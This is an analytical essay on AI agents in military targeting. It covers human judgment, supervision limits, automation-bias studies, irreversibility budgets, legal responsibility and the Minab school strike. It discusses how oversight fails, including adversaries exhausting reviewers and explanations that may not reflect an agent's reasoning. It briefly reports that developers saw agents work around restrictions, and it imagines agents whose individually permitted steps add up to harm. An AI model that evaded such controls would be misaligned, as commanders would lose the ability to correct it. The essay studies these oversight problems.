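She limits the conclusion to a subset of agents. She thinks human involvement can still reduce other risks, such as those from object-recognition software that identifies targets for one-way attack drones.

Davidovic describes what people lose to agents as authority, which takes two forms. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and epistemic authority is the right and duty to form the beliefs behind them. An agent with initiative gains some of both because it decides when to consult a person. For example, it might remember that tree shade altered the colour of an enemy vehicle last time, accept a lower level of confidence this time, and ask nobody. An agent that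 sets its own sub-goals also gains some control over how a commander's intent is carried out. If ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it works out what that requires and reorders its priorities when a new radar track appears, so the drones receive the agent's version of the order. Memory makes all of this harder to check, because an agent can act differently in two situations that look identical to an observer, who can't tell whether it knew something more or made a mistake.

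The continuous searching that the Pentagon describes for Agent Network fits part of this picture, but how much initiative an agent has is partly a choice. Davidovic argues that even coded rules about when to consult a human leave the decision with the agent, because a language model would have to interpret them. This is true of rules in the agent's instructions, but not of limits in the surrounding software, such as a drone interface that rejects any command without an officer's electronic key. Davidovic recommends roughly this kind of control later in the paper. So her first premise is true of agents with wide freedom to seek and discard evidence, but less true of others. Many military agents will probably have that freedom, because it is much of what makes them useful.

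**Which evidence reaches the human.** In Davidovic's account, why, when and how a force strikes a target depend mainly on the intentions behind the mission and the data on targets and available weapons. Agents would process both. This is the most convincing of the three premises, and a case without AI shows why. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Anyone trying to explain the error would first examine the reports he had received.

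Davidovic's test for whether a person's judgment helps explain an outcome is meant to be modest. The judgment must be among the factors people would cite first when explaining, in ordinary language, what happened. It is not enough that a strike required the person's approval.

But she says in one place that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation, and in another that it need only be a part. Suppose the commander strikes the probable launcher even though several families live nearby, because he knows from another briefing that it is due to fire on a crowded port at dawn. His weighing of the port against the families explains why there was a strike, while the agent's classification explains why the target was this truck and not the other. His judgment passes the weaker test, but whether it passes the stronger one depends on what needs explaining. If the strike hit a construction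 crew, people would ask why that truck was chosen, and the agent's classification would become the key part of the answer.

Judging human involvement by explaining the strikes that occur also overlooks the strikes a commander prevents. If he rejects one option in ten, those refusals may be his most valuable contribution to safety. However, he can base a refusal only on evidence that reaches him.

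Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is more about the purposes of the existing texts than their wording. The American directive and the CCW draft both regulate weapons, so an army could deploy a planning agent without breaching either. Davidovic also draws on a 2025 report by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which fits her concern more directly because it considers a system's whole life cycle and warns about the erosion of human judgment in decisions about the use of force.

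### Judgment in design, supervision and sign-off

Davidovic considers three ways in which people might still exercise enough judgment.

People design and test the agent, and international discussions increasingly accept that human control can begin before deployment. Davidovic agrees that people don't have to decide every step, but argues that their judgment can be too far removed from the result to serve its purpose. Once an agent has turned the goal into sub-goals and changed its plan based on what it remembers, neither the developers' intent nor the commander's can explain the result well.

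A comparison with the ship-defence gun supports her. Its engineers chose the speed and direction that make an incoming object a target, and those criteria explain each shot, whereas no engineer chose to treat the second truck as a crane. Designers can still exclude whole classes of outcome, for instance by blocking any strike option within a set distance of a hospital. Such a limit would be an effective use of human judgment in advance, but it would not help with the two trucks. The ICRC treats testing and predictability as ways to make human control meaningful, which suggests that they support a person's judgment during an operation rather than replace it.

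Someone could also supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic accepts that true oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment, but she doubts it is possible in real time, given how much data an agent processes and how many choices it makes along the way. Any workable overseer would probably be another AI system, with its own interpretations. The human would then be checking whether the overseer works properly, which is a different judgment from deciding whether a truck is a launcher.

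Her doubt is strongest if supervision means following everything the agent does. A supervisor could review only certain choices, such as every vehicle the agent rules out, but reviewers have limited time and tend to trust software that is usually right. The White House memorandum also sets a lower standard than hers. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An officer who sees the wreckage of a crane and switches the agent off has controlled it under this definition. That protects the next crew, but the officer's judgment does not explain the first strike.

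The most common defence of military agents is that a person makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. We would attribute the mistake to what the officer left out, not to the prosecutor's signature on the charging papers.

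The analogy works well for the crane, which the commander had no reason to ask about, but it depends on the missing alibi. Davidovic adds that the evidence usually determines what a conscientious prosecutor does, which is not in itself a defect, since good judgment is supposed to follow the evidence. If the officer had handed over the complete file and the prosecutor had dropped the case because of the video, she would have exercised real judgment. A sign-off is hollow when the person signing can't tell what is missing. The analogy therefore shows only that approval is worth little when an agent controls the file and the commander has no other access to it.

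Diplomats have worried about a similar problem in weapons. A 2024 CCW draft extended its description of autonomous weapons to include those that need only "nominal human input" after activation. The British group Article 36 supported this in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a way to close loopholes.

### Commanders have always relied on filtered information

Davidovic faces a harder objection from the way headquarters already work. No general reads the raw intelligence. Analysts choose which images to open, staff officers choose which reports to pass upward, and a commander may see three of the dozens of options considered. If filtered evidence makes judgment ineffectual, commanders' judgment has been ineffectual for as long as they have had staffs. Ramos depended entirely on what others told him, yet he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility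 were his, and few people would call his role nominal.

The best reply is that human staff use human judgment when they filter, and the required human judgment need not all be the commander's. The police officer in Davidovic's example made a choice, and an investigator can ask him why. If an agent drops the alibi, an investigator looking for a human decision has to go back to whoever built the agent or allowed it to discard evidence, and those people knew nothing about this suspect. Davidovic similarly argues in a footnote that people who oversee agents are several layers removed from the key facts.

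A commander can ask an analyst why she set a truck aside and hear that she isn't sure. An agent will also answer, but it generates its explanation when asked, and that explanation may not match what led to the classification. The commander has also worked with the analyst and knows when she tends to be wrong, whereas an agent whose memory changes may not behave as it did last week.

Disagreement can also be lost earlier, when an agent combines sensor readings. When two analysts disagree about a vehicle, their commander learns that the evidence is in doubt. But if an agent wrongly merges a radar reading of one vehicle with a camera reading of another, the commander sees a single vehicle and may see no sign that the sensors conflicted.

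Agents may still be better than human staff in some respects. Analysts get tired, defer to rank, hide mistakes and leave no record of an image they barely looked at, whereas an agent can log every search. For safety, what matters is which makes fewer serious errors, and that could be the agents. The difference is deeper for responsibility and dignity, because when an agent leaves out evidence that would clear someone, there may be no person who decided to leave it out. The objection therefore defeats the claim that filtered evidence is enough to make judgment hollow, but not the narrower claim that filtering by a machine removes a human judgment that used to be there.

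### Whether agents could improve human judgment

Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where he thinks they compute but do not judge. He still believes that AI systems might have changed the outcome in 2009 by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. The three inputs he describes all agreed, so a useful contradiction would have had to come from another source, perhaps the positions of his own men. An agent that found it would have given him a reason to wait. Software used this way raises a doubt the commander would not otherwise have had, and the outcome then depends more on his judgment.

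A single strike by a first-person-view drone in Ukraine can require three to six people, and CSIS argues that only software can solve this problem of scale. It wants AI at the core of large unmanned forces, along with performance evaluation, analysis after each mission and tools that trace how a model reached a decision. It also warns that indefinite caution has risks too, because Russia is learning from the systems it fields. This is mainly an argument for speed and scale, but it also bears on judgment, because an agent that finds a launcher the analysts would have missed gives the commander a choice he would not otherwise have had.

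Davidovic doesn't deny these benefits, but she argues that better performance mostly improves safety, and that a more accurate agent may still make mistakes that no person's judgment accounts for.

An agent's effect on a commander's judgment could depend heavily on how the headquarters uses it. The commander is better informed if the agent searches for reasons not to strike and analysts keep access to the original images, but more dependent on the agent if its summary replaces those images. Ramos reasons from one firefight and Davidovic from how agents work, so neither can show which effect would dominate in practice. Trials comparing commanders' decisions with and without an agent, including cases where the agent had wrongly discarded something, would be better evidence.

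### Davidovic's advice

Davidovic thinks a ban on agents for these functions is unrealistic. She instead advises governments to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard in parts of the kill chain where it cannot work. In those parts, she argues, nominal oversight or a final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" and can do harm by drawing attention away from measures that might reduce the risk. She wants new testing methods, including attempts to make agents fail and trials of people and agents working together. She also wants guardrails, and controlling software in which some parts run without a language model interpreting them.

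Human Rights Watch starts from a similar worry about autonomous weapons but concludes that an inherent lack of meaningful control should be grounds for prohibition. This position has one clear advantage over Davidovic's, which a government could quote to drop the demand for human judgment without adopting any of her substitutes.

That would be a misuse of her advice, since she would keep human judgment where it can affect the outcome and limit how far removed from the outcome it may be. Those limits would depend on which of the four purposes the judgment serves. For the launcher agent, one limit might be a fixed software rule that withholds every strike option until an officer has looked at the images of each nearby vehicle the agent ruled out. The officer would then be judging the trucks, and could see that the crane was a launcher. The rule would also slow the agent down, which an army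 that bought it for speed may not accept.

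## Why agents are hard to supervise during an operation

An officer needs time to look at every vehicle an agent ruled out. Suppose a headquarters has six reviewers who each work an eight-hour shift, giving it 48 hours of reviewing a day. If agents produce 600 strike options a day and one person reviews each, every option gets a little under five minutes. If they produce 6,000, each gets about 29 seconds. These times leave no room for breaks, discussion or second opinions.

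Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many. The AI system's rate isn't far-fetched, given that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Staffs may shrink at the same time. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff. This is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

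*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can check. Reviewers then tend to approve by reflex. Evidence from ordinary computer users suggests how this happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because approving each action could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A soldier may not be able to turn off approval prompts, but can still approve them without reading.

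A headquarters facing 6,000 options could restore the 288 seconds per option by employing sixty reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes another approach, proposed by Microsoft, in which people review only high-impact or uncertain actions. But every strike is high-impact, so this would not reduce the number of strike options they have to review.

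### Misread orders and small steps

More time helps a reviewer only if the mistake is visible in what the agent presents, and a misread order often isn't. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) points out that a drone flying between fixed waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction. An agent, however, has to interpret ordinary language at each stage of its work. The launcher agent took "keep strike options ready" to mean an aircraft within fifteen minutes' reach, but the commander may have meant only that the staff should have a plan on file. If so, the two well-prepared options on his screen give him no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, even though an aircraft is circling near a border where he would not have sent it.

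Asking the agent to restate the order before it starts would catch some of these errors, but not those that arise later, when the agent has to make a choice that the order didn't cover.

Steps that are each harmless on their own can also add up to harm. The launcher agent may redirect three surveillance drones, sending the first up the northern road, the second to check a side valley and the third to get a better angle on the trucks. Each move is sensible and within the agent's permissions, but after the third nobody is watching the river crossing to the south. By the time someone recalls the drones, an enemy column has crossed. The commander never decided to leave the crossing unwatched, and a reviewer who approved the moves one at a time might not have noticed that together they had this effect.

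### When the operator's picture falls behind

Supervisors also need to know what the agent is doing now, which may have changed since they last looked. Suppose the commander checks the map and, ten minutes later, orders the agent to leave the northern truck alone, meaning the crane. If the launcher has driven north past the crane in the meantime, the order protects the launcher instead.

People can miss an agent's actions even when they watch it continuously. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised an agent as it used websites containing manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so fast. Participants also focused on the path the agent had chosen more than on the rest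 of the page. Even so, in 14 of 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising, largely because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. A headquarters can't stop an agent as freely if doing so means losing the launcher.

There is little evidence about how people supervise agents on longer tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents. Most delegated fairly small tasks and could review the finished work instead of monitoring the agent live. A commander can review a draft plan in the same way, but reviewing a strike afterwards cannot protect the people it hit.

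### Planted data and errors passed between agents

An adversary can exploit all of these weaknesses with decoys, false signals or planted text. A human reviewer is a weak defence if he checks the agent's conclusion against the same falsified feed. An adversary can also target the reviewer directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. On a battlefield, an enemy might put out fifty cheap decoys, hoping that reviewers stop looking closely before the real launcher appears.

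Errors spread further when one agent's output becomes another's input. Small error rates compound along the chain, as they do over one agent's long job. Suppose that each strike option takes twenty steps, shared among several agents, and that each step is right 99% of the time, with independent errors. All twenty steps would succeed about 82% of the time, so at 600 options a day, about 109 would contain at least one error. Many of those errors might be trivial, but reviewers would not know in advance which options contained errors or which errors mattered.

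If errors cluster in the same chains instead of occurring independently, more chains will be free of error, but the faulty ones will be more convincing because their steps agree with each other. An agent that checks the "crane" by reading the first agent's note will probably confirm that it is a crane. A third agent may then report that two sources agree. The commander sees what looks like corroboration, as Ramos did in Afghanistan, although every report goes back to a single mistake. Software that traces each conclusion to its original sensor would help if reviewers have time to use it.

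### Whether people trust machine advice too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. Writers on military AI often assume it occurs. Shereshevsky argues that they have seldom had evidence for it and have overlooked the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice because it comes from a machine. Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets support part of his criticism.

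In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In trials with the easier images, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

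The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task. The model adjusts for both, but the study can't show that military training caused the difference. Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, though this figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so some cadets counted as rejecting the advice may have agreed with it from the start.

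Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

The largest experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. It showed 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed this difference. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

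One of those limitations matters here because participants who approve fewer strikes on AI advice than on human advice may still defer too much to both. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a study that involved Britain's defence science laboratory. They asked 295 members of the public to say whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with advice that was wrong for half of the faces. On average, participants followed wrong AI advice on 17.9 of 40 faces and wrong human advice on 16.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without advice, people in an earlier study got about a third of such faces wrong, which would be 13 in 40. The wrong advice therefore led to some additional errors, and its source made little difference.

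In a 2024 Australian experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets twelve short films each. The cadets played a gunner deciding whether to shoot a stranger approaching friendly troops. Some films carried AI-style labels on people and objects, and some labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets chose correctly. But the researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. A sample of 81 could also miss a modest effect.

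Together, these experiments are good evidence against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but they are weaker evidence about agents. In the American and Australian tests, people judged one object that they could see. An agent's supervisor reviews finished work many times a day, having seen little of how the agent produced it.

### Errors that leave no visible sign

An October 2026 experiment with a coding agent comes closer to that situation, although its participants were not soldiers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small programming tasks. The agent's code sometimes was correct, sometimes failed an automatic check, and sometimes contained a "silent" defect that the check didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the check did not prove the code right, but participants still missed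 the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Those who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. If checking a strike option properly also took 10.8 minutes, the six reviewers could check about 267 a day. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 288 seconds is too little time to check an option properly and 29 seconds is far too little.

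A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening correct task. The second group contained just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a good agent's usual pattern of many correct results with an occasional hidden error is close to the worst case for a supervisor. Older research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people using simpler automation also made more automation-bias errors when the system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

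The advanced programmers caught 57% of silent defects and the beginners caught 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people caught. This suggests that an army should choose reviewers who could have done the analysis themselves. Such reviewers will become harder to find if agents take over the work that trains analysts.

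Another obvious remedy, warning people that the AI can make mistakes, has had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images of cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of image. On that type, people working alone made errors in 4% of cases. People with AI help made errors in 32% of cases if they had been warned and 35% if they hadn't. The warning helped more in a later phase, when errors fell to 15% among people who had been warned and 24% among those who hadn't.

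Explanations can persuade people to accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which an AI disagreed with a person's first choice. Given a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience were better at telling the difference, switching 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. This is a reason for caution about the Israeli result, because explanations that make soldiers trust a system as much as an intelligence officer are an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

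Tiredness also affects judgment. In a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, tired operators became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cueing did not improve alert operators' performance, but with it their detection did not get worse as they tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks, working without AI some of the time, and dropping targets that reward people for output. An army could do all of this, but it would operate somewhat more slowly.

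### A limit on irreversible actions

Reviewers will miss things, so it makes sense to limit how much an agent can do between reviews. The first of Sahoo's two ideas for this is that control is a matter of degree, and is only as good as its weakest dimension. In his invented example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing while an enemy feeds them false data. At the worst moment, six measures of control range from 0.58 to a perfect 1.0. Sahoo takes the lowest figure as the score, rather than the average of 0.78, which would look tolerable. Drones that respond promptly to every signal are still poorly controlled if they are acting on a false report.

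His second idea is an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (impossible to undo, such as transmitting permission to release a weapon). The scores add up as the agent works. When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must stop and ask for approval.

To use made-up numbers, the launcher agent might have a budget of 1.0, where redirecting a drone uses 0.3 and calling an aircraft forward uses 0.4. Redirecting two drones and calling the aircraft forward would use up the budget, so the agent would have to stop just before it moved the third drone and left the southern crossing uncovered. A reviewer would then consider the moves together, while he could still prevent the harm. He would also make one decision instead of four, which should reduce fatigue.

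The budget depends on someone scoring actions in advance, but moving a drone may be harmless one night and decisive the next. A large budget can also allow the actions it is meant to stop. Each drone in Sahoo's scenario has a budget of 5.0, which would allow five actions with the maximum score before any pause, so a commander would still need a separate rule that reserves certain actions for people. The budget also covers only what an agent does to the world, so classifying the second truck as a crane would presumably use none of it.

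AI developers, including Anthropic, reported in 2026 that their agents had sometimes worked around restrictions, so the running total should be kept in software that the agent cannot alter. Nobody yet knows how well such a budget would work in practice. Sahoo's scenario is hypothetical, he reports no field test, and he acknowledges that his measures still need to be calibrated against real data.

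### What US Army Cyber Command does

US Army Cyber Command, which plans to staff a whole cyber protection team with agents, has described a more cautious approach. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports an October talk in which the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all of its work with agents had a human in the loop for now. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, each agent has the same work role as a human, and every AI team checks in with its human team daily. A governance board then decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

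Starting an agent on routine tasks and widening its authority one task at a time is sensible, and it keeps permission separate from ability. But the board faces the problem that Dissanayake and colleagues found. After a run of good results on routine work, the people watching may be less likely to spot a hidden error. Eubank gave no figures on how often staff catch mistakes.

He said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, someone checking on the agent once a day would have to review the equivalent of about three months of the officer's work each time.

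## Who is responsible when an agent contributes to unlawful harm

When a reviewer misses a hidden error and people die, someone should answer for it. Suppose the agent in the launcher example confused the two trucks, the commander approved a strike on the "launcher", and the missile killed five people working on a crane. No special law covers this. ABC17 News reports that much of the legal framework for military AI comes from older law about who is responsible for a decision. Under that law, the state, individual soldiers, commanders and suppliers can all be responsible, but the proof required differs for each.

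### Four kinds of responsibility

The state is, in principle, the easiest to hold responsible. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, and Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in that role. The crane workers' families would not have to identify the officer who erred or prove that anyone meant harm, and the state would be responsible whether the officer had relied on an analyst or an agent. The families would still have to show that the strike broke international humanitarian law, which doesn't forbid every mistake. A strike on a crane that any careful staff would have taken for a launcher may be lawful. But if the staff had a clear image of the crane's boom and nobody opened it, they probably failed in their duty of precaution.

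Getting a state to pay is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts often refuse claims about combat. Iran sued the United States there over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. The two governments settled in 1996 without any court ruling on what had gone wrong. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but did not accept legal liability.

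Criminal liability depends on what a particular person knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Neither the United States nor China has joined the treaty, but its definitions show where a prosecution would fail. The commander believed that he was attacking a launcher, so he did not intend to attack a civilian truck. If the agent estimated that three people lived nearby when thirty did, he also lacked the knowledge required for the second crime. The engineers who built the agent did not know about the truck, and a court cannot try the agent itself.

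Lower standards of fault would cover more cases. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so a commander who fired despite knowing that the agent often mistook cranes for launchers could be guilty under that standard. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, which requires only neglect. But a conviction for skipping a check is much less serious than one for an unlawful killing.

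Command responsibility looks better suited to agents because it doesn't require intent, but it does require a crime by a subordinate. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A general who had read ten reports of misidentified trucks should have known that more would follow. But an agent can't commit a crime, and the officer who approved the strike in good faith hasn't committed one either, so there may be no crime for which the general could be held responsible. Proof also depends on records, and a headquarters that never counts its agents' errors leaves little evidence that anyone should have known about them.

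Families could also sue the supplier over a defective product, but American courts give military contractors strong protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court shielded contractors that build equipment to reasonably precise specifications approved by the government, provided they warn it of dangers they know about. The supplier of a general-purpose language model may not qualify, because the government doesn't specify the model in much detail. But a claim can also fail because it arises from combat. A federal appeals court rejected a suit on that ground in 1992, when relatives of the airliner's passengers sued companies that had helped to build the Vincennes's combat system. A supplier could also argue that the army chose the databases, the permissions and the number of reviewers.

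### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than evidence. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap", and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
2. Neither the programmers nor the commander can foresee or control each choice of a system that learns and acts by itself.
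3. Holding the machine responsible is empty, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. For some deaths, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, since fighting a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

The usual argument is that the commander is responsible for the decision to deploy, and can be blamed for releasing an unpredictable system near people it might kill. This seems right for an agent known to behave erratically, but it is less convincing for one that is nearly always right. At a headquarters that handles 600 strike options a day, an agent that errs once in 600 would still produce about one bad option a day. The commander can foresee that some option will be wrong but not which one, and criminal liability mostly depends on what he knew about the strike in question.

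The gap is also not entirely new. A human analyst who honestly mistakes a crane for a launcher commits no war crime, and neither does the commander who believes her. But her superiors can retrain or remove her. With an agent, the nearest equivalent is to examine whoever set its permissions and the pace of its work. The reply is therefore strongest if responsibility moves up the chain of command, to the people who decided that an error rate was acceptable. An army could make this easier by naming, before deployment, the officer who accepts that rate. This would not make the officer guilty of a killing he neither intended nor knew about, so some of the gap in criminal law would remain.

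### The moral crumple zone

Blame may fall on the wrong person rather than on nobody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

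One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Afterwards, the pilots' errors received more attention than the automation that had left them out of practice.

An officer who has 29 seconds to review each strike option is in a similar position. His name is on the approval, and attributing the error to automation bias would make it sound like his own failure. Officials who stress that a human makes every final decision also make it easier to blame that human afterwards. But Elish is describing how people assign blame, and her idea doesn't clear every operator, since some will be careless. An investigator could distinguish careless reviewers from those in the officer's position by asking how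 long the reviewer had, what he could see, and what would have happened to him if he had said no.

### Legal review of new weapons

A legal review is supposed to find problems with a weapon before it harms anyone. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews new weapons under its own policy.

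Lawyers reviewing a missile can study its accuracy and the effects of its warhead, and the missile will be much the same in five years. An agent that only drafts strike options may not get a review, because it destroys nothing and officials can say that it isn't a weapon. The protocol's phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and some lawyers argue that it includes software that shapes whom an army attacks, but the protocol doesn't define it. Congress may settle part of this for American forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". The change would probably bring the launcher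 agent under the directive, which doesn't cover it now.

A state should also review a weapon again after a significant modification, but it is hard to say which changes to an agent are significant. A new language model could change how the agent tells a crane from a launcher, even if the screens and permissions stayed the same. The Pentagon has a 30-day target for fielding new commercial models, so a three-month review could easily end after the staff had replaced the version under review. One workable answer would be for engineers to rerun a fixed set of test cases after every update and bring in lawyers when the results or the agent's permissions change. However, the agent's memory would still change between tests.

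Even a thorough legal review might rule out few agents, since almost any agent has some lawful use. The lawyers could attach conditions, such as a ban on using the agent to propose targets in towns. After a wrong strike, those conditions would also be evidence of what the command knew about the agent's weaknesses.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The best-known real case involves a decision-support system, and no public evidence shows that an agent took part. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including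 at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object.

The American investigation began in March, after a preliminary assessment, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). AP (2026) reported that officials said early on that the United States was responsible and blamed outdated intelligence. An independent team outside Central Command submitted its findings to the command in April. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, a US official said the later delay was due to a need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

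Congress has struggled to get the report. Senators tried in June to block much of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until he handed it over, and lawmakers demanded its release again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published it by 23 October, so most of what the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people.

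Accounts from people involved in the internal review mostly concern bad records. They told Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes, that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Maven then included the site in its recommendations for the first day. The same people said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a group of senators said those cuts removed over 90% of the civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands.

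The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date, and approved the strikes anyway. NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group, attributes this to a CNN report and adds "if confirmed".

AI's role in the Minab strike is less certain than its role in the campaign. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role at Minab. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. There is no published official finding that AI caused the strike.

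*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses in Congress argued on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had already given the official position in a video statement quoted by Newswav, saying that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab, but this was his own assessment. Both sides could be right, because someone may well have approved the target and the approval may still have been useless as a check.

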